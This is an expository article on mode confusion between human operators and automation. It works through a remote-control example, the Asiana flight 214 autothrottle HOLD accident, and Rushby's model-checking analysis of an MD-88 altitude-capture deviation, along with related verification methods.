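# Mode confusion and automation surprises between human operators and verified automation

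## Modes, mental models and what verification leaves out

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the system, such as a pilot, driver, wheelchair user or software developer. Mode confusion is an automation surprise that arises because the system is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes. Most of the research comes from aviation, where psychologists documented such events as autopilots took over more of the flying. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began to write mathematical models of what the machine does and what its operator plausibly believes it does, and to have a computer search for where the two models differ.

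When an aircraft goes somewhere the pilot did not intend, often nothing has broken, the software has met its specification, and the pilot has followed their training.

### One button, two effects

A mode is a state of an automated system that has its own rules for responding to inputs. A universal remote control has modes, and Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares using one to turn off the television to a pilot's mix-up between two autopilot settings.

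Suppose a remote control works both a television and a set-top box. One button selects the television, another selects the box, and a power button switches the selected device on or off, so the power button's effect depends on the mode. After thirty seconds without a press, the remote returns to television mode, which is convenient for a household that mostly uses the television. Someone selects the box, watches for a few minutes, and presses power to turn the box off. The television turns off instead, because the remote has changed modes.

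The return to television mode is an indirect mode change, one that the operator did not command. A lamp beside each device's name would be an annunciation, a display or sound that indicates the current mode to the operator. Without a lamp, the remote has hidden modes, which change how it responds but are not visible to the viewer.

The viewer's belief that the remote stays where it was left is part of a mental model, which is what an operator believes about how the system behaves and can't be observed directly. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, defined a surprise as the system behaving differently from what this model predicts. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, also count it as mode confusion when a crew does not fully understand how the automation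 behaves in certain modes. Rushby's narrower sense is more useful for diagnosis, because a brighter lamp helps someone who has lost track of the mode but does little for someone who is wrong about its rules.

### Searching every state

A state machine is a list of the states a system can be in and the transitions between them. For the remote and its two devices, each state specifies the mode, whether the television is on, and whether the box is on, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Four events cause transitions: pressing either of the two selection buttons, pressing the power button, and thirty seconds passing. A formal description like this of how the automation actually behaves is called a machine model.

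Analysts cannot load a mental model into a computer, so they write a user model in its place, usually a state machine based on manuals, interviews or the designers' intentions. The viewer's user model needs only two states, "television selected" and "box selected". It has no timer and changes state only when the viewer presses a selection button.

The analyst then runs the two machines in step. Each state of this composite model is a pair of states, one from each machine, so there are 8 × 2 = 16 conceivable pairs. The analyst checks that the mode in the machine model equals the mode in the user model in every reachable state. A property that must hold in every reachable state is called an invariant. A model checker starts from the initial pair, follows every possible transition, and records each new pair until it finds a violation or there are no new pairs left.

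With the timer removed, the search reaches 8 pairs and the invariant holds in all of them. A full search with the timer reaches 12 pairs, and in 4 of these the remote is in television mode while the user model has the box selected. These 4 are error states, pairs in which the user model is wrong about something the task depends on, in this case which device the power button will switch. The checker also produces a counterexample trace, the sequence of events that leads to the violation. The last row below adds what happens if the viewer then presses the power button.

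| Event | Machine model | User model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Television mode | Television selected |
| Press "box" | Box mode | Box selected |
| Thirty seconds pass | Television mode | Box selected |
| Press "power" | Television switches | Box should switch |

A different mismatch occurs if the remote beeps as it changes back but the user model does not include the beep. The machine's state and the user model's state then form a blocking state, in which the machine can do something the user model rules out. The viewer at least learns from the beep that something is wrong.

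Real systems are much larger, and each added variable multiplies the number of states. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, call this state explosion one of the major obstacles to model checking. Analysts usually deal with it by leaving details out of the model. Rushby argued that an analyst looking for mode confusion needs only the transitions between modes, not what the system does within each one. The alternative to model checking is theorem proving, in which an expert guides software through a logical derivation. It works better for large or numerical systems, but it takes far more skilled labour, and Bolton and colleagues consider it less likely to reveal behaviour the analyst did not anticipate.

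The obvious alternative to both is putting test pilots in a simulator. Rushby granted that a test pilot is a better stand-in for a line pilot than a small state machine is. But simulator trials can cover only a small fraction of the possible joint behaviours of pilot and automation, whereas a model checker covers all of them using a cruder model of the pilot.

### What a proof of correctness covers

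Formal verification uses such tools to prove that a model of a system has a stated property. If the remote's specification includes the line "return to television mode after thirty seconds", an engineer could prove that the software does exactly this after every possible sequence of presses. The proof would be sound, but the viewer would still turn off the wrong device.

The engineer's proof shows that the machine meets its specification. However thorough, it cannot show that the machine will never surprise its operator, because the operator's expectations are not part of the statement it proves. The remote, television and box can each be correct while the combined system of person and devices fails.

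Part of the problem may be that the specification was incomplete and should have included the operator. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues compared their proofs about a flight guidance system to exhaustive testing, but added in a footnote that they made no "claim for perfection", because nobody could guarantee that they had listed every needed property or stated each one correctly. Adding properties that cover the operator is difficult. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) point out that engineers can model machines because they design them, whereas models of people are considerably harder to develop. They write that safety analysis has traditionally left the operator out, except as someone who mitigates the machine's hazards.

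Meanwhile, proofs about components now take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude, in collaboration with the firm Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. The proofs cover 239 test entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs establish that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

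That guarantee is valuable, but the remote control with its unwelcome timer could fully satisfy it. Easily produced proofs of this kind remove one class of failure and leave mode confusion as common as before, so it may well make up a larger share of the failures that remain. Butler and colleagues similarly expected that problems associated with automation would matter more in aviation as other kinds of accident became rarer, often through new automation.

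### Mode error in the cockpit

The psychological account is older than the formal one. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that the classic concept of mode error no longer fitted the automation it was applied to. The concept came from studies of simple devices such as word processors, where the user sets the pace and the machine changes only when the user acts. They cited the psychologist Donald Norman's recipe for producing errors, which is to have something work "one way in one mode and another way in another mode".

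An airliner's autopilot changes mode when the pilot commands it, but also when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or when the system intervenes to keep the aircraft within safe limits. A pilot who misses a change that nobody commanded can therefore err by failing to act. Pilots need to track and anticipate what the automation does, a skill Sarter and Woods called mode awareness.

One example is the Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, which puts the engines at idle and ignores programmed altitude limits. It could enter that mode in at least three ways, including when the pilot selected a lower altitude while the automation was already acquiring the previous one. On Sarter and Woods's reading, the pilot did not realise that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the old target, so he had no reason to expect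 that selecting a new altitude would also change the mode, and he may not have been watching the display for a change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

Sarter and Woods also reported an experiment in which twenty airline pilots flew a mission on a part-task simulator that included events designed to test what they knew about the automation. When the scenario called for an aborted takeoff, 65% did not disconnect the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, because they were unaware that it was controlling thrust. Only four of the twenty handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he had followed standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Some of the pilots who made mistakes could describe the active modes accurately in the debriefing. Sarter and Woods called such knowledge inert. This is a problem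 for anyone who writes user models, because a model based on what operators can recite may be more accurate than the one they act on.

Two sets of figures from the 1990s recur in the literature, and both are now repeated without their original context. The first is a count of 184 mode-awareness incidents, which Vakil and Hansman (2000) explain in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched NASA's voluntary reporting system, which offers partial amnesty to people who report, for the years 1990 to 1994, using keywords such as "mode", "capture" and "annunciation". They found 300 reports and kept 184 as relevant to flight crew automation issues. This category included more than mode confusion. Programming errors, which could be as slight as one mistyped character, were among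 the most common entries. Because pilots chose whether to report, the count can't show how often such incidents happened.

Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation surveyed pilots for its *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998), which is often dated 1999 because the Flight Safety Foundation reprinted it that year. The bureau distributed 5,023 forms through airlines in the Asia-Pacific region and got 1,268 back, about a quarter. Of these pilots, 73% said they had on occasion inadvertently selected a wrong mode, 61% agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise, and 31% said that mode changes could occur without adequate indication. Only 9% thought there were too many modes. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. The 73% also doesn't measure confusion, because a wrong selection can be a slip of the hand that the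 pilot notices and corrects at once.

### From causes to models

Butler and colleagues, who worked at NASA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, traced mode confusion to at least three sources: opacity, or poor display of the automation's state; unnecessary complexity in the automation; and an incorrect mental model. The remote control has all three problems, since it has no lamp, its timer is unnecessary, and its owner does not know about the timer. Each source calls for a different repair, and some repairs are more dependable than others. Butler and colleagues thought human factors research had concentrated on opacity and made significant progress there. But operators can miss changes even when they are displayed. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, reported Boeing research in which 30 to 40% of mode changes went undetected, although the cockpit display drew a green box around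 each one.

Because automation is complex and operators can form wrong mental models of it, analysts need to examine its logic closely, and formal methods are well suited to this. From 1997, Nancy Leveson and colleagues catalogued design features that tend to confuse operators, so analysts could search for those features without modelling the operator. Rushby's more direct method, first presented at a workshop in 1999, runs a model of the user alongside the model of the machine.

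He answered the objection that nobody can read a pilot's mind by saying that the aim is to find designs likely to cause errors, not to prove that errors are absent or to learn how any particular pilot thinks. The user model therefore only has to be plausible, and training materials or human factors specialists can supply one. If the search finds a conflict, designers have a concrete scenario to examine. If it finds none, they know only that this machine model is consistent with this user model, and a pilot who believes something else can still be surprised. Even a conflict may be spurious, since Bolton and colleagues warn that an invalid model can produce problems the real system does not have, as well as hide ones it does.

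## Asiana Airlines flight 214: an autothrottle that worked as designed

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 other people were seriously injured. The sky was clear and the runway was in full view. Roger Cox, who investigated the operational side of the accident for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), wrote in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the automation "worked exactly as designed but the crew misunderstood it".

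### How the autothrottle stopped controlling speed

An aircraft's speed depends on both its thrust and its pitch, the angle of its nose, so the 777's automation can control speed in two ways. In speed mode, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to maintain the airspeed the pilot has selected. In flight level change mode, the autopilot controls airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle switches to thrust mode and supplies the power for a climb or descent. The autothrottle also has a HOLD mode, in which its motors are off and the levers stay where the pilot puts them. According to Cox, Boeing added HOLD so pilots could adjust thrust temporarily without disengaging the autothrottle.

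The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus A320 captain training on the 777. The pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing. The airport's electronic glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent visually. Five nautical miles from the runway, they were about 400 feet too high.

The pilot flying had just set the target altitude to 3,000 feet, the altitude the aircraft would climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. He then selected flight level change to descend faster. Because the aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, below its target, the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle in HOLD. This was an indirect mode change, because he intended only to reduce thrust, not to give up automatic speed control. From then on, neither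 the autopilot nor the autothrottle controlled the airspeed.

The times and speeds below come from the NTSB's accident report, long passages of which the pilot James Albright reproduces in a case study.

| Time | Event | Autothrottle mode | Selected speed (knots) | Actual speed (knots) | Height (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:25 | Pilot selects flight level change | Speed, then thrust | 152 | 172 | 1,550 |
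| 11:26:33 | Levers reach idle | Thrust, then HOLD | 152 | 165–169 | 1,300–1,500 |
| 11:26:38 | Pilot selects approach speed | HOLD | 137 | 165 | 1,300 |
| 11:27:15 | Aircraft passes 500 feet | HOLD | 137 | 137 | 500 |
| 11:27:32 | Instructor notices low speed | HOLD | 137 | 120 | 200 |
| 11:27:39 | Low-airspeed alert sounds | HOLD | 137 | 114 | 124 |
| 11:27:43 | Instructor pushes levers forward | HOLD, then thrust | 137 | 110 | 90 |
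| 11:27:50 | Aircraft strikes seawall | Thrust | 137 | 106 | – |

At 500 feet the airspeed matched the 137 knots the pilot had selected, but only momentarily, because it was still falling. The engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. A pilot who checked only the airspeed at that moment would not have known that nothing was maintaining it.

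The crew came close to restoring speed control by accident. The pilot flying called for "flight director off", referring to the display that guides pitch and roll. Each pilot has a switch for it, and with the autopilot disconnected, turning both off would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on, but the instructor turned off only the flying pilot's switch. The NTSB noted in its board-meeting slides, *Operational Factors*, that Boeing's 777 flight manuals did not mention this way of resetting the autothrottle.

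### What the crew believed

The pilot flying told investigators that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed as long as it was on. He believed that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, the autothrottle would take over again when the pilot let go. He also expected it to apply go-around thrust at minimum speed, much as a protection on the Airbus A320 does. He said he was not confident that he understood the system and thought he needed to study it more.

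He was partly right. The 777 has a "wake-up" feature that engages the autothrottle if the airspeed stays below a threshold for one second. According to Cox, at that flap setting the threshold was 8 knots below the reference landing speed, or 124 knots on this flight. But the feature does not work in HOLD. The aircraft had slowed to 122 knots by 19 seconds before impact, and the NTSB's tests indicated that a go-around begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have cleared the ground. Without the exception for HOLD, the wake-up feature might well have prevented the accident.

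Earlier in the approach, the autothrottle had switched from HOLD back to speed mode automatically when the pilot selected a different autopilot mode. This may have supported his belief, because someone who did not know the rules for leaving HOLD could easily take it as evidence that the autothrottle always resumes.

The word HOLD appeared at the top of both pilots' main displays, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed the change. The pilot flying was busy with the levers and the nose, and the instructor was probably attending to the flaps. The box disappeared at 11:26:43, and the word stayed on the displays for another minute. Even if the pilot flying had read it, he might not have acted, because he also misunderstood what the autothrottle would do after an override.

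Many other pilots shared the misunderstanding. An Asiana instructor captain told investigators that if a pilot selected flight level change in a similar situation and then pulled the levers back, the autothrottle would stay in speed mode and advance the levers once the pilot released them. Another said he did not know what would happen, and two answered correctly. A ground instructor who had encountered the exception three times in flight had warned his students about it, including the accident pilot, but called it an "anomaly".

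Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB, collected such examples in a statement that partly dissented from the report. In 2010, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed when the autothrottle of a Boeing 787, which uses essentially the same logic as the 777's, failed to maintain speed in HOLD. Boeing clarified the 787's manuals, but Sumwalt wrote that nothing was done for the 777. He may have slightly overstated this, since a simulator instructor told investigators that he had learned of the exception from a 2012 update to the 777's manual. In a column published by Informa Markets, Sumwalt recalled asking a United Airlines 777 captain about the exception four years after the accident and getting the wrong answer.

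### What the NTSB attributed to the crew and to the design

NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) lists only the crew's actions and omissions as the probable cause. The crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed inadequately, and were late to begin a go-around after they saw that they were too low and too slow.

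The NTSB listed the complexity of the automation first among the contributing factors. It found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the autothrottle and autopilot inadequately, which "increased the likelihood of mode error". The other contributing factors were nonstandard communication between the pilots, poor training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. The agency called for a simpler design and better training.

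The pilot's deactivation of speed control therefore counts as crew error, and the reasons he did not understand what he was doing count as contributing factors. Sumwalt gave those reasons more weight and wrote that the pilot's expectation had created the conditions for the crash.

Asiana and Boeing had a similar disagreement. The trade publication AIN (2014) reported that Asiana criticised the autothrottle and argued that the low-speed alert left too little time to recover. Boeing pointed to "numerous cues" that the approach was going wrong. Cox, too, found the crew's inaction hard to understand, because 28 seconds passed between the speed dropping below 137 knots and the instructor advancing the levers.

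These positions are compatible. The crew should have abandoned the approach at 500 feet, but according to industry statistics, crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to landing. This approach was much more dangerous because the pilots were relying on a speed control that was no longer active.

### Why component verification would have passed

The behaviour the NTSB documented can serve as a list of requirements for the automation. Boeing's specifications would be far more detailed, but these requirements are the ones relevant to the accident.

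| Requirement | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| In flight level change, supply thrust to reach the target altitude | Levers advanced to climb towards 3,000 feet | Yes |
| Let the pilot override the levers at any time | Pilot moved them to idle | Yes |
| After an override in flight level change, enter HOLD and stop moving the levers | Autothrottle entered HOLD | Yes |
| Display the change to HOLD | HOLD appeared on both pilots' displays | Yes |
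| Stay in HOLD until a listed exit condition occurs | Mode changed only after the instructor added thrust | Yes |
| Wake up at low speed, except in HOLD | Autothrottle was in HOLD and did not wake up | Yes |
| Sound an alert at low airspeed | Alert sounded at 114 knots | Yes |

As with the remote control's timer, proving every item on this list would not have prevented the surprise. The pilot assumed that an armed autothrottle always maintains the selected speed, which was not on the list. A verification tool would have quickly shown this to be false, but only if someone had entered it as a property to check. An engineer who knew the design would have had no reason to enter it, because the exception was deliberate.

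The low-speed alert met a requirement that did not suit a landing approach. According to the NTSB, the alert was designed to prevent stalls in cruise, where an aircraft has plenty of height. On flight 214 it sounded 11 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was already at about the limit of its ability to recover.

### Finding where belief and state diverged

One way to analyse such an accident is to find when the crew's beliefs about the aircraft stopped being true. Silva and Hansman (2016), in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, define divergence as an inconsistency between the state an operator assumes and the actual state that is large enough to affect the outcome. They used a model of how people take in and process information to look for the causes of divergence in eleven accidents involving mode confusion. Eight of these involved autothrottles.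 In the other three, crews who were confused about other automation flew the aircraft into terrain.

Their earlier 2015 comparison of the autothrottle cases uses the times of divergence, convergence (when the crew's picture matches the aircraft again), recovery and impact. As an illustration, applying this to flight 214 with the times in the NTSB's report puts divergence at 11:26:33, when the autothrottle enters HOLD. Convergence comes 59 seconds later, when the instructor sees 120 knots and thinks the autothrottle may not be working. He pushes the thrust levers forward 11 seconds after that, and the aircraft hits the seawall another 7 seconds later.

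Most of the available time had gone before anyone noticed the problem. But when the instructor noticed it, 18 seconds before impact, an immediate go-around would probably still have worked. Either an earlier warning or a faster response could therefore have changed the outcome. The NTSB attributed the slow response to surprise, nonstandard communication and confusion about roles.

The starting point of the confusion is a matter of judgement. The pilot misunderstood the aircraft's state from the moment the autothrottle entered HOLD, but he had misunderstood the autothrottle's rules since his training. An analyst could also place the start eight seconds before HOLD, when he selected flight level change to descend and the aircraft began to climb. He noticed that surprise at once, but his response to it put the autothrottle into HOLD, which he did not notice.

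### Tracing the unsafe action to its causes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for the causes of an unsafe action across the whole organisation. It treats people and automation as controllers, each of which acts on a model of the process it controls. If a pilot's mental model is wrong, it can cause an unsafe action. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to mode confusion and uses the 777's autopilot as its example.

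John Thomas (2018) lists four basic steps. Applying each step to flight 214 is an illustration based on the NTSB's findings, not an analysis by Bishop and colleagues.

1. **Identify the losses and hazards.** The loss is death or injury and the destruction of the aircraft. The hazard is an airspeed too low for a safe approach.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The pilots control thrust directly and through the autothrottle. Their feedback comes from the mode display, the airspeed indicator and the position of the levers. Boeing and Asiana influence the pilots through manuals and training, and need reports back from pilots and instructors.
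3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The pilot leaves the levers at idle while the speed falls below 137 knots and the autothrottle is in HOLD.
4. **Identify the scenarios that lead to them.** The pilot expects the autothrottle to add thrust. He has missed the word HOLD, and his simulator training demonstrated the wake-up feature without its exception.

The fourth step also involves the airline and the manufacturer. Cox found that the ground instructor's warning never reached the company's manuals or Boeing. The FAA test pilot's concern did reach Boeing, but led to clearer guidance mainly for the 787. A state-machine comparison of the pilot and the autothrottle would miss both failures because it includes neither company. It would show that the pilot's belief conflicts with the design, but not why so many pilots held that belief or who could have corrected it.

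A model checker could check the rule "an armed autothrottle maintains the selected speed" and find the path that violates it, through flight level change and the manual override to HOLD. It would also find a path with no override, because the autothrottle enters HOLD by itself when the levers reach idle during a flight level change descent. An STPA team has to think of these scenarios, and it cannot prove that it has found them all.

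### Inferring a belief from an action

Both analyses above reconstruct the pilot's belief from interviews. In *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, Ahrenbach (2018) tries to deduce that belief from the pilot's actions. The work extends a logic of pilot knowledge that he developed with his colleague Goodloe, and includes flight 214 as a short case study.

Let *p* be the statement "the autothrottle is on", K*p* "the pilot knows *p*", and B*p* "the pilot believes *p*". The symbol ¬ means "not". Each action has a safety precondition, a statement that must be true for the action to be safe. In this case study it is *p*, and the argument runs as follows:

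1. The autothrottle is off, so *p* is false, and the pilot sharply reduces thrust.
2. B*p*, because the logic assumes that pilots act only when they believe the action is safe.
3. ¬K*p*, because nobody can know something false.
4. BK*p*, because the logic assumes that people who believe something also believe that they know it.
5. ¬K¬K*p*. If the pilot knew that he did not know *p*, he would also believe that he did not know it, which would contradict line 4.

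The pilot does not know that the autothrottle is on and is unaware that he does not know, so he has no reason to check. Ahrenbach suggests that a flight computer could infer from a pilot's inputs what he does not know and display it. On flight 214, the computer could have given an additional warning when the pilot acted as though the autothrottle were controlling speed.

The example does not quite fit the accident. Ahrenbach codes HOLD as "off", although the autothrottle was still armed. He also means to formalise the moment when the pilot lowered the nose, but his formula contains a reduction in thrust. That reduction caused HOLD to engage, so *p* was still true when the pilot made it. Replacing the thrust reduction with the nose-down input would correct the order of events.

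The assumption in line 2 is harder to repair. Pilots also make slips, take risks they recognise, and act without considering a precondition. A computer that used this logic would attribute all of these to false beliefs. It would also need a correct list of safety preconditions for every action. An engineer who overlooked the exception for HOLD when writing the manual could overlook it again when writing the list.

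### What certification asks for

In 2004, before the accident, the FAA wrote that crews' lack of awareness of modes and mode changes was a significant safety vulnerability. In 2006, as Rosenkrans reported, it amended its rule on flight guidance systems, Part 25.1329, for the first time since 1964 and harmonised it with the European rule. Manufacturers now have to consider known sources of confusion, such as speed and heading knobs that feel alike.

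The accompanying guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1329B, recommends an extra visual cue when an armed mode becomes active, such as a flashing box for about ten seconds. It also suggests sounds for some situations when the autopilot is nearing its limits, so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects. The 777 already drew a box around HOLD for ten seconds, and all three pilots missed it. Rosenkrans also described a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended path.

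Rule 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in 2013, covers the behaviour of cockpit equipment as well as its displays, and requires operationally relevant behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous". The 777 had been certified in the 1990s, before the rule existed. How the rule would apply to HOLD depends on who must be able to predict the mode's behaviour. An engineer with the list of exit conditions could predict what the autothrottle would do, but several of Asiana's instructors could not.

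The NTSB also recommended a low-energy alert that would account for airspeed, altitude and engine response time during an approach. Such an alert could warn a crew early enough to recover, even if they misunderstood the autothrottle's mode.

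## The MD-88 altitude capture: running the pilot's model beside the autopilot

On flight 214, the pilot changed the autothrottle's mode himself. In a simulator study that Everett Palmer of NASA reported in 1995, an autopilot changed mode by itself a tenth of a second before the captain turned a wheel, and turning the wheel then had an effect he did not expect. Researchers have returned to the episode repeatedly because it is small enough to model completely.

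### An aircraft that did not level off

Palmer's study used simulators of the DC-9 and the MD-88. The 22 airline crews who took part flew realistic missions lasting two hours, and five altitude deviations occurred. In the deviation examined here, the crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet.

The autopilot's vertical modes, also called pitch modes, include these four:

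| Pitch mode | What the autopilot does |
|---|---|
| Vertical speed | Climbs at the rate set on a wheel |
| Airspeed | Climbs at whatever rate maintains the selected airspeed |
| Altitude capture | Levels the aircraft off smoothly at the target altitude |
| Altitude hold | Maintains the current altitude |

In vertical speed or airspeed mode, the aircraft climbs indefinitely unless the capture, a separate setting, is armed. If it is armed, the autopilot switches to altitude capture mode when the aircraft gets close to its target altitude, and disarms the capture as it switches.

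The captain entered an altitude of 5,000 feet, which armed the capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he changed to airspeed mode, and the capture stayed armed. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to altitude capture mode and disarmed the capture setting. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode with the capture still disarmed, so nothing limited the climb.

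The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," as the aircraft passed its target altitude. He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly. On a real flight, the extra 500 feet could have taken it into airspace assigned to another aircraft. According to New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree*, the episode took less than 20 seconds, and Palmer was interested in how crews averted disaster as well as in what went wrong.

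When the mode changed, "ALT" disappeared from the cockpit display's window for armed modes, and "ALT CAP" appeared in the window for the pitch mode. But nobody can read a display and stop a moving hand in a tenth of a second. In *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, an outline on a University of California San Diego website, the pilot looks at the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the mode display before he reaches for the wheel. The mode changes while he is reaching, so by this account he did check the mode but acted on outdated information.

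### Writing down the two machines

Rushby's machine model has one variable for the pitch mode, which takes the four values above, and another for whether the capture is armed. The user model has one variable, "ideal capture", which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the target. Together, the variables have 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conceivable combinations.

In the user model, the pilot believes that the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, while the capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The pilot also believes that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot switches it off. The user model does not include altitude capture mode. Rushby did not count this omission as a fault, because a useful mental model leaves out details that the pilot does not need. A pilot could know about altitude capture mode and regard it as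 just the way the autopilot carries out a capture.

The captain's remark gives this user model some support. The capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it, but he concluded that it had never armed. Someone would conclude this if they believed that an armed capture could not disarm before the aircraft reached the target altitude.

Six events can change the state of the two machines:

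| Event | Machine model | User model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Pitch mode becomes vertical speed | No change |
| Pilot selects airspeed | Pitch mode becomes airspeed | No change |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | Pitch mode becomes altitude hold | No change |
| Pilot presses capture button | Capture arms, or disarms if armed | Ideal capture switches on or off |
| Aircraft nears target | If armed: pitch mode becomes altitude capture and capture disarms | No change |
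| Aircraft reaches target | If armed or in altitude capture: pitch mode becomes altitude hold and capture disarms | Ideal capture switches off |

The real autopilot will level the aircraft off if the capture is armed or if it is already flying the capture. The two machines therefore agree when this invariant holds:

ideal capture = (capture armed **or** pitch mode is altitude capture)

The model contains no speeds, climb rates or altitudes. It also allows impossible sequences, such as reaching the target before nearing it. Rushby left these in deliberately, because extra behaviour can add violations of an invariant but cannot remove any. If the loose model has no violations, a stricter version will have none either. However, some violations may be false alarms, which the analyst has to examine and rule out by adding detail.

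Rushby could instead have written the pilot's expectation as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had analysed the same episode and wrote that the pilot expected arming the capture to lead eventually to reaching and holding the altitude. Rushby found this hard to express as a formula because it needs an exception for a pilot who disarms the capture, and "eventually reaching the altitude" requires a model of how the aircraft climbs. In a state machine, disarming is another transition, and the analyst only needs to compare modes.

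### Three steps to a surprise

Rushby ran the search in Murphi, a program from David Dill's group at Stanford University. It took 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time to find this counterexample:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Ideal capture | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Holds |
| Pilot presses capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Holds |
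| Aircraft nears target | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Holds |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | Fails |

This sequence matches what happened in the simulator, except that it skips airspeed mode. After the second event the capture is no longer armed, but the invariant still holds because the aircraft is flying the capture. The pilot's next action turns the hidden difference into an error state.

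Murphi stops at the first violation it finds, but working through the table of events by hand shows that any of the pilot's four actions during altitude capture breaks the invariant in this model. Selecting vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold leaves the capture armed in the user model, although the autopilot has already disarmed it. Pressing the capture button arms the capture in the autopilot but switches it off in the user model. The pilot's expectations stay correct only if the pilot takes none of these actions until the aircraft has levelled off.

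### Each repair exposes another mismatch

Leveson and Palmer had found the problem by reading a formal specification rather than by a search. They wrote the specification for the relevant part of the autopilot and checked it for the kinds of design feature that Leveson's group had found to cause confusion. This led them to the indirect mode change into altitude capture and its interaction with the arming setting.

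They proposed that the capture should stay armed during altitude capture mode and disarm only when the autopilot enters altitude hold. A pilot who turned the wheel during the capture would then change only how the aircraft climbed, and the autopilot would still level it off.

Rushby translated this repair into his own model and ran the search again. The search found a new two-step counterexample, in which the pilot arms the capture and then selects altitude hold. The repaired autopilot disarms the capture when it enters altitude hold, but the capture is still armed in the user model. A pilot who paused the climb partway and then resumed it could pass through the target altitude. The unrepaired autopilot did not have this problem, because selecting altitude hold during a climb left the capture armed.

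Rushby then let altitude hold suspend an armed capture without disarming it, so that the capture would take effect again when the climb resumed. The third search found another sequence, in which the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears its target, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. This disarms the capture, but the autopilot is already in altitude capture mode and keeps flying the capture.

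He wrote that the best solution to this was not obvious. For simplicity, he made the autopilot ignore the capture button during altitude capture. Murphi then reported no error after exploring 7 states and firing 41 rules.

Vertical speed, airspeed and altitude hold can each occur with the capture armed or disarmed, which makes six states. Altitude capture now occurs only with the capture armed, which adds a seventh. Murphi tries all six events in each state, except for the capture button during altitude capture, so it fires 6 × 7 − 1 = 41 rules.

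The last repair depends on how Rushby wrote the model. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, point out that he coded the machine and the mental model as a single set of rules. Other researchers model the two separately, including Buth for this same case and Degani and Heymann in their work on autopilots. One of Rushby's rules describes how the capture button changes both the autopilot and the pilot's expectation, so when he blocked that rule during altitude capture, he blocked both effects.

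The successful result therefore assumes that the pilot knows the button does nothing in an autopilot mode that is missing from the user model. If the user model responds to the button separately, the sequence that caused the third mismatch causes a fourth. The pilot presses the button and believes the capture is off, but the press has no effect and the autopilot levels the aircraft off.

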